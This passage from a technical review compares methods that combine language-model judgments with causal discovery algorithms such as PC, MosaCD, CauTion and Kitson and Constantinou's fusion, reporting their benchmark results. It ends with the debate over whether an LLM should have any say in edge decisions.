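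4. Starting from the directions that remain, it works out others from the test results.
5. If some lines are still undirected, it settles them using the model's votes.

In step 4, MosaCD looks for non-colliders before colliders, whereas PC looks for colliders first. Lyu and colleagues argue that PC's order is riskier with limited data. When PC tests whether two variables are independent, most of the sets of variables it can hold fixed leave out any particular third variable, so it has more chances to mistake that variable for a collider. On their benchmarks, PC was right in 73% of its collider decisions and 92% of its non-collider decisions.

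With GPT-4o-mini, MosaCD had an average F1 of 0.76 over 13 graphs, compared with 0.66 for the next-best combined method. About 5% of its starting directions were false, compared with 27% for PC. On the Insurance network, F1 was 0.36 before any lines were given directions, 0.78 after adding the model's consistent answers, 0.85 after working out further directions and 0.87 at the end. Checking the model's answers against the tests in step 3 made almost no difference on any of the three networks for which the paper reports results by stage. Asking in two orders may already have removed most of the bad answers, since GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever option came first.

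MosaCD can't restore an edge that PC removed in step 1. With 100 rows from Insurance, even perfect directions would have given an F1 of only 0.44, and MosaCD reached 0.35. Lyu and colleagues prove that step 4 adds no errors if the undirected edges, the test results and the starting directions are all correct, so this guarantee doesn't cover a language model's mistakes either.

### Arguments between facts

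*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* treats the result of each independence test as a claim that other claims can defeat. In its four-variable example, education and race both affect occupation, and occupation affects income. On simulated data, one test correctly finds that education and race are independent, but another wrongly finds that they stay independent among people with the same occupation. Given the other results, they can't both be true. PC would accept both and get arrows wrong. The paper's argumentation method ranks the results by strength and drops the weakest until some graph is consistent with the rest.

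The researchers then added arrows from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the model five times which arrows must exist and which can't, and kept only the answers that were the same all five times. A required arrow counts only if the data support an edge between the two variables. The table shows average F1 on the random graphs with variable names from CauseNet. MPC is the version of PC that supplies the tests.

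| Method | 5 variables | 10 variables | 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no data | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| MPC | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| MPC with Gemini's arrows as hard constraints | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Argumentation | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Argumentation with Gemini's arrows | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Gemini's arrows improved both methods at every size. Argumentation had little advantage over plain hard constraints, and at 15 variables it did slightly worse. One reason is that a faulty test can remove an edge, and the method then does not use any correct arrow Gemini suggests for it.

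In runs where the model's arrows, used as constraints, were poor (F1 below 0.33) and the test results were good (0.66 or higher), adding the constraints lowered the final F1 by 0.12 on average. The current version of the method treats the model's arrows as fixed, so when they conflict with the data, it discards test results, some of them correct, until the conflict disappears.

The damage was far smaller when Gemini was given only variable names, with the worst group losing 0.01. Descriptions usually improved the constraints, but they could also mislead the model. The researchers plan to weigh the model's arrows against the strength of the tests, which would make the arrows more like a soft prior.

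### Estimating how far to trust the model

*CauTion* estimates the model's accuracy before choosing how much weight to give its answers. It runs PC, GES and CaMML, and accepts their shared answer for every pair of variables on which all three agree. On Win95pts, they agreed on 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs, which left about 97 in dispute. Their shared answer was correct for 99.6% of the pairs they agreed on, so about 11 of the accepted answers were wrong.

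Next, it asks the model about 30 of the agreed pairs and counts how often the model matches the algorithms. It estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing it with the other two. From these it calculates a trust weight:

- α = (m − 0.5)³ / [(m − 0.5)³ + (a − 0.5)³]

where m is the model's estimated accuracy and a is the algorithms'. A source that does no better than a coin toss counts as 0.5, which gives it no weight unless the other source is just as bad. *CauTion* calculates one weight for whether an edge exists and another for its direction. The final vote gives the model a share of α and the algorithms the rest.

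If the model is right 80% of the time and the algorithms 70%, the model's weight, α, is 0.77. If those accuracies are swapped, α is 0.23. When three equally accurate algorithms disagree about whether an edge exists, the vote is always 2–1, and the model can change the result only if α is above 0.25. The model therefore decides all of these votes when α is 0.77 and never changes one when α is 0.23.

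*CauTion* with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best SHD, or tied for it, on all six networks. It scored 13 on Insurance, compared with 22 for GES, and 28 on Win95pts, compared with 40. When the researchers let Claude settle every disputed pair, the results on Alarm and Win95pts were worse than those from a simple majority vote of the algorithms, so limiting the model's influence helped.

### Averaging two uncertain graphs

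Kitson and Constantinou's fusion method gives names and data equal weight. For each pair of variables, each source supplies four probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose they look like this for Smoker and Cancer:

| Source | Smoker → Cancer | Cancer → Smoker | Edge, direction unknown | No edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Names | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

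The data strongly indicate that an edge exists but don't favour either direction, so the direction comes from the names. The program then adds edges to the graph, most probable first, each in its likelier direction. It leaves out any edge with a total probability below 0.3 and any that would create a cycle.

Combining the language model's answers from variable names with the output of data-driven algorithms gave an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the algorithms alone and 0.57 for the model alone. The combination scored higher than both on 22 of the 26 graphs. It kept 379 of the 445 true edges that only the algorithms had found, and corrected 210 of the 312 true edges whose direction the algorithms had reversed or left unclear.

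SHD improved less, from 24.7 for data alone to 22.3, partly because the threshold is low. An edge with a score of 1 from one source averages at least 0.5, so it is kept even if its score from the other source is 0. This keeps false edges as well as true ones. On the Water network, fusion needed 70 corrections, compared with 54 for data alone.

Kitson and Constantinou also compared the graphs' equivalence classes. This comparison ignores any direction that data can't determine. The average SHD was 26.2 for fusion and 26.6 for data alone, so nearly all of the benefit of fusion came from the directions of arrows rather than from finding better edges.

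### Should a model have any say?

The 2025 position paper *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* opposes all of these combinations. It argues that a language model should never influence whether an edge exists or which way it points, even through a soft prior.

Part of the authors' argument is about how language models work. A model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal graph predicts each variable from its direct causes alone. In the sentence "Because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", the model uses "rained" to predict "walk carefully", although rain affects how people walk only by making the ground wet. They conclude that a language model has no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

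This shows that training doesn't guarantee correct causal answers, but the answers can still be correct, because a program that predicts words from other words can learn what people have written about rain and wet ground. The 96% accuracy on direction in Kitson and Constantinou's study would be hard to explain if models had learned nothing about causes.

The paper's other objections are more practical:

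- Algorithms' guarantees allow for reliable background knowledge, and a model's answers are unreliable.
- Adding a prior to a data score mixes quantities on different scales. The data score grows with the number of rows and the prior doesn't, so either can swamp the other.
- Researchers can inflate their results by putting information about the true graph into the prompt.

The objection about scales is fair when the prior is an arbitrary bonus. But if the prior is a genuine log-probability, adding it to the log-probability of the data is Bayes' rule, and the prior should matter less as data accumulate. Such a probability is hard to get from a model whose stated confidence is so unreliable. Batool and colleagues instead adjust two statistical measures and the model's judgment to a common scale, add them up for each disputed edge, and accept the edge only if the total is positive.

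The position paper would still let a model assist the search, for example by proposing a starting graph or suggesting changes, as long as the final graph is chosen by a score based on data alone. It reports that this finds good graphs faster and outperforms both algorithms alone and existing combinations. But the model may still decide the directions of the arrows, because graphs in the same equivalence class usually have equal scores, and a search that starts from the model's graph may have no reason to change them. If the rule did prevent this, it would discard the directions, which are the most accurate part of the model's answers.

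Darvariu and colleagues defend the opposite position in *Large Language Models are Effective Priors for Causal Graph Discovery* (2024). They use a model's judgments as a soft prior that narrows the graphs an algorithm has to consider. Batool and colleagues object that nothing in this approach stops the model from proposing impossible relationships, such as a test result that changes a patient's age. Their method has the model write rules about which kinds of variable can affect which others, then checks each answer against those rules.

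Others accept that the model is unreliable and try to limit the harm. Verma and colleagues treat it as a noisy expert. For each new batch of data, they run FCI, query the model about the edges where an answer would help most, and carry the conclusions into the next batch. Their graphs can mark an edge as uncertain, so a doubtful answer doesn't have to become an arrow. MosaCD and *CauTion* limit the harm in other ways. When variable names were meaningless, MosaCD did about as well as the same method without a language model, and *CauTion* ignores a model that it estimates to be no better than chance.

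These safeguards don't guarantee that adding a model won't make a graph worse. Fusion did worse than the better of its two sources on 4 of 26 graphs, and an analyst without a reference graph couldn't tell directly which four.
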